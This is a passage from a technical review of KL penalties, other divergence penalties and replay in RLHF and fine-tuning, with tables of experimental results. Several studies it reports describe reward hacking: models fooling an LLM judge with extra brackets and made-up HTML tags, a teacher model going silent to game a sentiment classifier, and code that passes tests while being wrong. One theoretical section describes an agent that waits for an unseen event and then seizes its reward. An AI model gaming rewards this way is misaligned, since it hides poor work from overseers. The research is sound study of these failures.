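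Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training Qwen models with three kinds of reward: a learned reward model for general instructions, another language model judging school mathematics answers, and a fixed rule that checks those answers and their format.

| Reward and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
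|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

*Results in percent, from Ackermann and colleagues. The first two rows give how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the others give true accuracy in mathematics.*

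In the reward-model experiments, every run was stopped early, based on its win rate during training. If the KL penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, it should have made no difference here, but it added 6 to 9 points. This is decent evidence that the penalty sometimes does more than Gao and colleagues found.

The penalty mattered most with the language-model judge. Without it, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model's true accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. With the fixed rule, the penalty didn't help, and the smaller model did about 8 points worse with it.

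Gradient regularisation, which does not hold the model near the original, beat the KL penalty in every row. It penalises large gradients of the reward, which steers training away from sharp peaks where a small change in the model changes the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward. They concede that the method could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen.

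How much KL is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2qM) ) )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.69 nats more KL, and increasing it from 600 to 300,000 justifies about 6.2 nats more.

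The derivation assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so it is not yet known whether the rule holds when RL changes the weights.

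### Rare outputs with very large errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Extreme errors are then far more likely than they would be under a bell curve.

Suppose that under the original model the chance of a measured reward above t is 1/t³, and that the highest rewards are all errors. An adapted model could raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to 1/√t, while keeping the original proportions among those outputs and among the rest.

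| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | Adapted chance | Gain in average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

*A worked example of the mixture, following the construction by Kwa and colleagues.*

As t grows, the measured reward rises without limit while the KL shrinks to zero. At the last threshold, the adapted model behaves exactly like the original 99.99 percent of the time, so it's no more useful, and its extra reward is error. Reverse KL multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by the adapted probability. The logarithm grows slowly, so making the outputs rarer lowers the KL by more than making them more extreme raises it. In the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the sum Z becomes infinite, so no best model exists.

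With thin tails, this trick no longer keeps the KL divergence small. If the chance of exceeding t were e^−t, a gain of 1,500 from the same kind of mixture would require a divergence of about 1,500 nats.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy-tailed rewards. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A test on random tokens was ambiguous for the larger reward model. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search showed no sign of heavy tails, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

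The theorem also shows only that such a model exists. RL would have to find it, and RL cannot reinforce an output that the model produces once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The result is therefore better read as a limit on what a small KL can guarantee than as a prediction of what RL will do.

Thin-tailed errors do not make the reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that such errors are harmless in the limit of a weak penalty if they are independent of true quality and true quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall. The most likely explanation, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that the errors are not independent of true quality, because the features that inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse.

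### An original model that is itself uncertain

The original model may be a poor standard of safe behaviour even when the reward has no extreme errors. A pretrained language model imitates people, but it gives some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an adapted model can therefore be close to the imitator but far from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time. An adapted model identical to the imitator has zero reverse KL from the imitator but infinite reverse KL from the people.

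Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour, with more weight for shorter programs. One such explanation is "act like these people until event E, then maximise reward". If E has never happened, this fits the data as well as the plain explanation, "act like these people". It gets less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer explanation gets at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the plain one, so an RL agent can adopt it with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats. That is the total over the agent's whole lifetime, however long it spends maximising a flawed reward.

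More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real language model is this imitator, so they looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B. The adapted model played a teacher talking to a student, and a classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the reverse KL over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After that, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less reliably.

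A KL limit of 10 nats still allows a model to adopt behaviour that the original would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. GPT-3.5 chose the original's conversations over the 10-nat model's in 85 percent of comparisons, and over the 20-nat model's in 89 percent. In longer conversations, the share of silent replies stayed the same or rose, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

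The experiment supports the part of the argument that says RL with a small KL budget can push an imitator into a simple, unhumanlike pattern. It does not show an agent waiting for a new event and then taking control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to test that.

Their remedy changes the original model rather than the penalty. A "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. It uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, KL from this imitator is at least as large as KL from the people, so limiting KL from the imitator also limits KL from the people. Nobody has a practical way to build such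 an imitator for a large language model.

### Bounded rewards and verifiable rewards

The simplest answer to heavy tails is to limit the reward to a fixed range. If it lies between 0 and 1, an output with a probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues agree that this works but point out a drawback when extreme outcomes are real. Stock returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a bounded reward gives a trading agent no incentive to stop a huge loss from growing.

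Fu and colleagues subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score and pass the result through a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. After one pass of PPO training with the raw reward, a judge preferred the adapted model to its starting point 0.1 percent of the time, after adjusting for length. With the sigmoid, the figure was 70.8 percent. Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average gave 0 percent, perhaps because the upper limit rose along with the rewards. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, so much of its benefit may come from stabilising the separate network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

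A cap doesn't address the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. The reward in their teacher experiment already lay between 0 and 1.

Another answer is to replace the learned reward with a check, such as running code against tests. Many developers have therefore dropped the KL penalty for such tasks. But checks can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar pattern late in training, when reward rises and validation accuracy collapses.

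Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably fix this using the checker's verdicts alone. If the checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong, swapping which one is right would change neither the verdicts nor the training record. Any update that suppresses the wrong answer in one case would therefore suppress the right one in the other. This also applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves without any information about which accepted answers are correct. The result is worst-case, however, and a penalty can still help if the original model rarely makes the errors that the checker misses. Their correction uses audits, in which someone establishes whether the answers in a sample of accepted ones are correct. It reduced accepted errors and raised correctness in the same experiment.

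### Chi-squared penalties

Reverse KL is lenient towards rare outputs because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(p || p0) = Σ p(y) × ( p(y) / p0(y) ) − 1

In the heavy-tailed example with t = 10⁶, the reverse KL is 0.034 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.001² / 10⁻¹⁸ = 10¹². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most the standard deviation of the original model's rewards times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If that standard deviation is finite, a small chi-squared divergence rules out a large gain from rare errors.

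*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training on a fixed set of comparisons. It changes one line of DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With chi-squared, the amount of data needed for a guarantee depends on how well the data cover the good model one hopes to match, whereas with KL it can depend on how badly they cover the worst model that training might choose. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the analysis to a broad family of divergences that includes both.

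In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the related Rényi divergences, which at order 2 equal ln(1 + χ²). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. Rényi penalties also kept the two models' scores in closer agreement when they attacked the reward model with unusual tokens.

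This supports the theory under the conditions it describes, but Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially, and they say that common reward models look thin-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also used the same penalty weight throughout. Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit could come from a stronger penalty.

Using a different divergence does not solve the imitator problem either. In the 20-bit example, the probability ratio between the agent and the imitator never exceeds about 2²⁰, so every Rényi divergence is at most the same 13.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance is worse than KL, because limiting it means that the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

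### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A penalty can also be set according to how wrong the reward might be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes a known correlation r between the measured and true rewards on the original model's behaviour. It penalises the square root of the χ² divergence between the two models' frequencies of visiting each situation and taking each action there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty weight as the standard deviation of the measured reward times √(1 − r²). With this weight, the penalised reward gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The multiplier √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5. In practice, someone has to estimate r, and a reward that correlates well on ordinary answers may still contain a flaw that only a heavily trained model finds.

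*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead corrects the reward for its possible errors before training on it. The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because a model kept close to the original is still trained to maximise a wrong reward.

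## Which inputs the penalty covers

A penalty on outputs directly limits change only on the inputs used to compute it. In the 2013 speech experiments, these were the new recordings. The penalty limits change on other inputs only indirectly, because the same weights produce every output. Engineers can choose which inputs to use, and this choice can matter more than the penalty's strength.

### A model with two weights

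Suppose a model has two weights and computes

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

The old task uses the input (1, 0). The new task uses the input (1, 1), for which the output has to rise by 2. If the two weights change by d1 and d2, the output changes by d1 + d2 on the new task and by d1 on the old one. Any two changes that add up to 2 therefore solve the new task, and (0, 2) does so without affecting the old one.

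Plain gradient descent does not find this solution. The loss, (d1 + d2 − 2)², has the same slope for both weights, so every step changes them equally. Training ends at (1, 1), which changes the old output by 1.

Now add a penalty, with weight λ, on the squared change in an output. (For outputs with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this is the KL divergence up to a constant factor.) Computed on the new input, it makes the loss

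(d1 + d2 − 2)² + λ × (d1 + d2)²

Both terms depend only on the sum of the changes, so the weights still change equally, and each stops at 1 / (1 + λ). Computed on the old input, the penalty makes the loss

(d1 + d2 − 2)² + λ × d1²

which is zero at (0, 2) for every λ.

| Penalty computed on | λ | Change in weights | Rise in new output | Change in old output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
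| New input | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| New input | 9 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Old input | Any above 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

*Where training ends in the two-weight example.*

The penalty on the new input reduces learning and forgetting by the same factor, as stopping early would. The penalty on the old input removes the forgetting without reducing learning, and its strength affects only how long this takes. With λ at 0.1, training first moves both weights by about 1, then corrects the old output about 40 times more slowly than it fitted the new one.

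### Penalising changes on the new data alone

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty on the new data using Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained all its weights on worked answers to finance or science questions, and penalised the reverse KL divergence on the tokens of those answers. They measured prior capability as the average score on five general tests covering graduate-level science, broad knowledge, school mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The original model scored 78.0.

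| Penalty weight | Finance: new task | Finance: prior capability | Science: new task | Science: prior capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 | | |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

*Scores in percent, from Chavan and colleagues. They ran the unpenalised control only on finance.*

On science, raising the weight a hundredfold lowered the new-task score by 5.8 points and recovered only 1.8 points of prior capability. On finance, it lowered both scores. At the largest weight, the model could no longer solve any of the programming problems, and its finance score was below the original model's 70.5 in the main experiments. This is worse than the two-weight example predicts, since there a stronger penalty at least reduces forgetting.

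Their own method, subspace tuning, restricts the weights instead. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Subspace tuning removes from every update any part involving the top 99 percent of these directions, on either the input or the output side. Each layer then processes any signal along the protected input directions exactly as before, whichever task it comes from, so the method needs no old inputs.

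In the comparison with subspace tuning, prior capability was 81.0 in the original model, 82.3 after finance training and 80.0 after science training. The new-task scores were 73.0 for finance and 80.1 for science. The method relies on the assumption that old abilities depend mostly on the strongest directions, which may not always hold. Chavan and colleagues had to relax the protection to 90 percent when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, on a different set of science questions. Prior capability then fell from 68.5 to 62.8, about the same as the 63.0 after plain fine-tuning.

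A penalty computed only on the new data sometimes works well. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Riemer, Miehling and colleagues trained LoRA corrections for four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, and penalised the reverse KL divergence on those examples. They also tested replay, which adds one or more web texts to the training data for each new example.

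| KL penalty weight | No replay: forgetting | No replay: learning | One web text per example: forgetting | One web text per example: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

*Averages over four model sizes, from Riemer and colleagues. Forgetting is the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks, and learning is the rise in similarity to the reference answers.*

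Without replay, a penalty weight of 0.01 removed 92 percent of the forgetting and only 28 percent of the learning. The two-weight example predicts equal proportions, but in that example every change to the new output serves the new task. Real fine-tuning also changes things the task doesn't require, perhaps including the model's general style, and a penalty can remove those changes with little loss of learning. The five writing tasks also resemble ordinary chatbot requests, so keeping outputs stable on them probably helps on general benchmarks.

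The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Chavan and colleagues trained every weight on long chains of reasoning, while Riemer and colleagues trained a small correction on short answers. But outputs on the new data evidently carry some information about old abilities, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting.

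### Old outputs on new images

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, developed a version of this penalty for image-recognition networks that have to learn a second task without any images from the first. To teach a scene-recognition network to recognise birds, they first run every bird photograph through the original network and record the probabilities it gives to each type of scene. They then add new outputs for the bird species on top of the shared layers. Finally, they train the network to match the bird labels on the new outputs and the recorded probabilities on the old ones.

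The recorded probabilities don't need to describe the photographs correctly, because they are used to preserve how the original network responds. Before comparing the old and new probabilities, Li and Hoiem take the square roots of each set and rescale them to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more influence. For example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). Li and Hoiem report that other reasonable measures of distance gave very similar results.

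This method has an advantage over the penalty in the two-weight example because it uses separate outputs. Its penalty applies to the scene outputs and the labels apply to the bird outputs, so they do not pull the same probabilities in opposite directions. The network usually learned the new task at least as well as with plain fine-tuning, and often slightly better.

Protection of the old task depended on the new images.

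| Old task and new task | Original network | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then everyday objects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet, then birds | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Scenes, then birds | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

*Accuracy on the old task in percent, calculated from the differences reported by Li and Hoiem. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Joint training uses the old images and labels as well as the new ones.*

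The method prevented more than half of the forgetting when the network learned objects or birds, but only 28 percent when it learned digits. Li and Hoiem had expected this, because handwritten characters are unrelated to ImageNet's classes and are a poor indirect guide to them. Joint training on the old images caused almost no forgetting, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks.

Another team independently developed a nearly identical method and concluded that old data are necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. The other team started with small datasets and added large ones, while Li and Hoiem did the reverse.

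### Stand-ins for the old data

The original training data for most modern language models are partly or wholly proprietary, as Prashant, Zhu and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026). The alternatives are similar public text and text generated by the original model.

Penalising changes on an input that only approximates the old one can still reduce forgetting. In the two-weight example, suppose engineers do not have the old input (1, 0) and penalise changes on (1, 0.2) instead. The weights then change by (−0.5, 2.5), which completes the new task and moves the old output by 0.5. This is half as far as with no penalty, though in the opposite direction.

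Riemer and colleagues took their web texts from OpenWebText, a public collection, and trained the models to predict each next token in them. Without a KL penalty, training on one web text per new example reduced forgetting from 15.4 to 5.4 points and had little effect on learning. Adding the weakest KL penalty reduced forgetting further, to 2.8 points, and the models learned slightly more than with plain fine-tuning.

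In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a forward KL penalty to the replayed text and show that the original model can generate this text. In a small demonstration, a two-million-parameter model learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. The model forgot nothing, whereas without replay its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed.

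They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether they computed it on real pretraining text or on text the model had generated. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

Generating suitable text is harder with a chatbot, because a chatbot normally needs a prompt, and nobody has a set of prompts that represents everything the model learned. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document. Its samples resembled pretraining data and included the start of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code.

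They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Llama's training data are not public, so for comparison they also replayed data from OLMo 3, an open model. The KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting with either kind of text. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

A small example shows why the two losses behave so differently. Suppose that at some point in a text the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The adapted model starts with the same probabilities. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the model's scores is p − p0, which is zero, so the penalty exerts no pull until something else changes the model. For next-token training, the gradient is p minus the label, and its average depends on who wrote the text:

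- In text from the original model, the tokens occur 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The average gradient is zero, but a single sample of the first token gives (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which is noise.
- In text from another source, they might occur 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time. The average gradient is then (0.2, 0, −0.2), which steadily pushes the model towards the other source.

Marek and colleagues suggest this second effect as a possible explanation for the OLMo result. It does not explain why next-token training on web text helped Riemer and colleagues. Riemer's team also tried text written by the model itself and found that it varied too little to make a meaningful difference. The two teams used different models, benchmarks and trainable weights, so it isn't clear why their results disagree.

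### What the replayed text leaves out

Replay can make forgetting worse on inputs it does not cover. Suppose the two-weight model has a second old task, with the input (0, 1). Plain training changes the output for that input by 1. A penalty on (1, 0) shifts the whole change to the second weight, so that output changes by 2 instead.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, give the most direct evidence on the choice of inputs. They used 9,600 short-answer questions to teach three chatbots, each with about three to four billion parameters, new facts from engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. They kept the forward KL penalty and its weight of 0.25 fixed and varied only the text used to compute the penalty.

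| Penalty computed on | New facts learned | Change in IFEval | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new answers | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| The original model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | about −3 | 2.4 |

*Percentage points, averaged over three models and two subjects, from Shi and colleagues. Average forgetting covers five benchmarks, including IFEval.*

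Without a penalty, the models copied the brevity of the new answers, and their typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower case, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. A penalty on the new answers barely helped with IFEval because it covered the same short answers the model was learning to imitate. A penalty on the original model's answers to general instructions kept the model to its usual behaviour where that behaviour matters.

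Text that the model generates without a prompt lies somewhere in between. It resembles pretraining data, so it preserves general knowledge better than it preserves chatbot habits. This weakens the Verilog result, because Marek and colleagues measured forgetting there only with three sets of multiple-choice questions. One was MMLU. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, plain fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by only 0.4 points, but it lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, by 44.9. The Llama model may therefore have lost some of its ability to follow instructions without its multiple-choice scores showing it.

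The source of the replayed answers also matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced the model's own answers with the instruction dataset's answers, using next-token training for both, average forgetting rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Replacing the KL penalty with next-token training on the model's own answers raised forgetting only from 2.4 to 3.1 points.

The replay prompts covered instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. The five benchmarks test much the same abilities, so the result is weaker evidence about abilities that neither the prompts nor the benchmarks include.

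Coverage can be narrow even within a single task. EWC had failed to preserve control over the tone and grammatical gender of translations. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* found that mixing examples of these requests into the training data did preserve it, but not for differently worded prompts that were missing from the added examples. Examples of tone requests also did not consistently preserve control over gender, or the reverse.

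*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It has a frozen copy of the original model write both the questions and the answers for a bank of tasks, then mixes these with the new examples. In Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this reduced forgetting even on tasks outside the bank and kept the gains on the new task. Replaying real data from earlier tasks also reduced forgetting of those tasks but did not eliminate it.

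### Computing costs and learning rates

Riemer and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times as much compute with a KL penalty on the new examples, because each example also has to pass through the original model. With LoRA, the original and adapted models share their main weights, so memory doesn't have to hold a second copy. Replay multiplies the compute needed for training by one plus the number of replayed texts per new example.

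Adding more replay soon stops reducing forgetting. Without a KL penalty, forgetting was 5.4 points with one web text per example, 4.6 with three and 4.9 with seven, although training with seven takes four times as much compute as training with one. Marek and colleagues usually made their replay batches a quarter of the size of the new-task batches. Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of new and replayed answers, but the replayed answers averaged about 340 tokens and the new ones 30, so their method trained on roughly eleven replayed answer tokens for every new one.

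Replay can also shorten training by reducing the forgetting that a high learning rate causes. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and below a certain point halving the rate only doubled the number of steps. With replay, a model could reach the target loss much sooner at a high learning rate, without the usual forgetting.

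The diminishing returns are consistent with the two-weight example, where a lower learning rate reaches the same end point of (1, 1), only later. Smaller steps can prevent the extra damage that large, erratic updates cause, but they don't specify which outputs training should preserve.

A better learning-rate schedule can still reduce forgetting a lot without old data. Prashant and colleagues prove that the forgetting caused by one small step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. They therefore set the learning rate in inverse proportion to that square root, so it is lowest when the model fits the new data worst.

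They tested this by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about fictional authors. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5 percent accuracy on the new facts but lowered the average of four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate limited that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts was only 65.8 percent. With the adaptive rate, accuracy was 83.3 percent and the benchmark average rose by 0.1 points. On Llama-3-8B, the adaptive rate reduced the drop in the benchmark average from 9.0 to 1.2 points, with no loss on the new task.

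The bound applies to every old input at once, so no one has to choose which inputs to protect. For the same reason, the method can't prioritise more important abilities.

### Models with no spare capacity

Even when the penalty covers all the right inputs, there may be no setting of the weights that learns the new output and keeps the old ones. Suppose the two-weight model has to keep its outputs on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can do so only if neither weight changes, which rules out any new learning. With λ = 1 on each penalty, both weights change by two thirds, so the new output rises by 1.33 instead of 2 and each old output moves by 0.67. A larger λ would preserve the old outputs better, but the new output would rise less.

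Marek and colleagues argue that small language models can reach this state through very long pretraining. They cite estimates that a modern language model can store two to four bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with six million parameters can hold at most about three megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish text (about 17,000 tokens per parameter) and another on 20 tokens per parameter.

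They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The briefly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and the penalty weight determined how much. In further tests with a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data.

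Marek and colleagues found that among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite with plain LoRA fine-tuning, where forgetting rose from 9.3 points in the smallest Qwen model to 20.9 in the largest. The larger models started with higher scores, but the proportion lost also rose, from 19 to 31 percent.

Spare capacity may help only when the training method uses it. In experiments by Chavan and colleagues, Qwen3 models lost 30 to 38 points of prior capability after five passes of plain fine-tuning on science, and the loss did not shrink with model size. With subspace tuning, the loss fell from 8.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.6 at 4 billion and 0.9 at both 8 and 14 billion.

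It is hard to tell how close deployed models are to the limit. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring stored information directly, and most of their models had at most 46 million parameters. However, they note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run, well beyond the 17,000 that caused problems in their experiment.

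## Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task after training, predicts how much a model has forgotten. The relationship held for both SFT and RL, even though their RL runs on language models had no KL penalty. However, a KL penalty computed on new data can fail to prevent forgetting, as it did when Chavan and colleagues trained a model on finance and science answers.

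### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The SFT examples came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting with six general benchmarks for the language models and with opening and closing drawers for the robot.

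RL improved performance on the new task and left older abilities nearly unchanged, whereas SFT reached similar new-task performance only with substantial forgetting. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some older ability at first but lost it quickly as new-task accuracy rose. In chemistry, this trade-off was much the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Two further experiments on the chemistry task tested whether RL forgets less because it samples from the current model or because it trains away from bad answers. A method that sampled answers from the current model but trained only on the correct ones behaved like ordinary RL. A method that trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than training away from bad answers.

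### A task with many right answers

Finding out what predicts forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, which would be too expensive with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test from images of handwritten digits. The network has to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so 0 and 8 are both correct for an image of a 4. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

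One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled each even digit either 0 or 4 and each odd digit either 1 or 5. The two versions had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence from the original network on digit images, both versions and RL fell on the same curve.

They then compared this with other measures of change using R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. A perfect predictor scores 1.

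| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

*Fit to forgetting in the digit experiment, from Shenfeld and colleagues.*

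The Fisher information in this comparison came from the old task, as in elastic weight consolidation, but it predicted forgetting much less well than a KL divergence computed without any clothing images. One possible reason is that the Fisher approximation is accurate only for small changes, and many of the runs may have changed the model too much.

In the language-model experiments, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also examined whether RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The sparse updates came from bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically.

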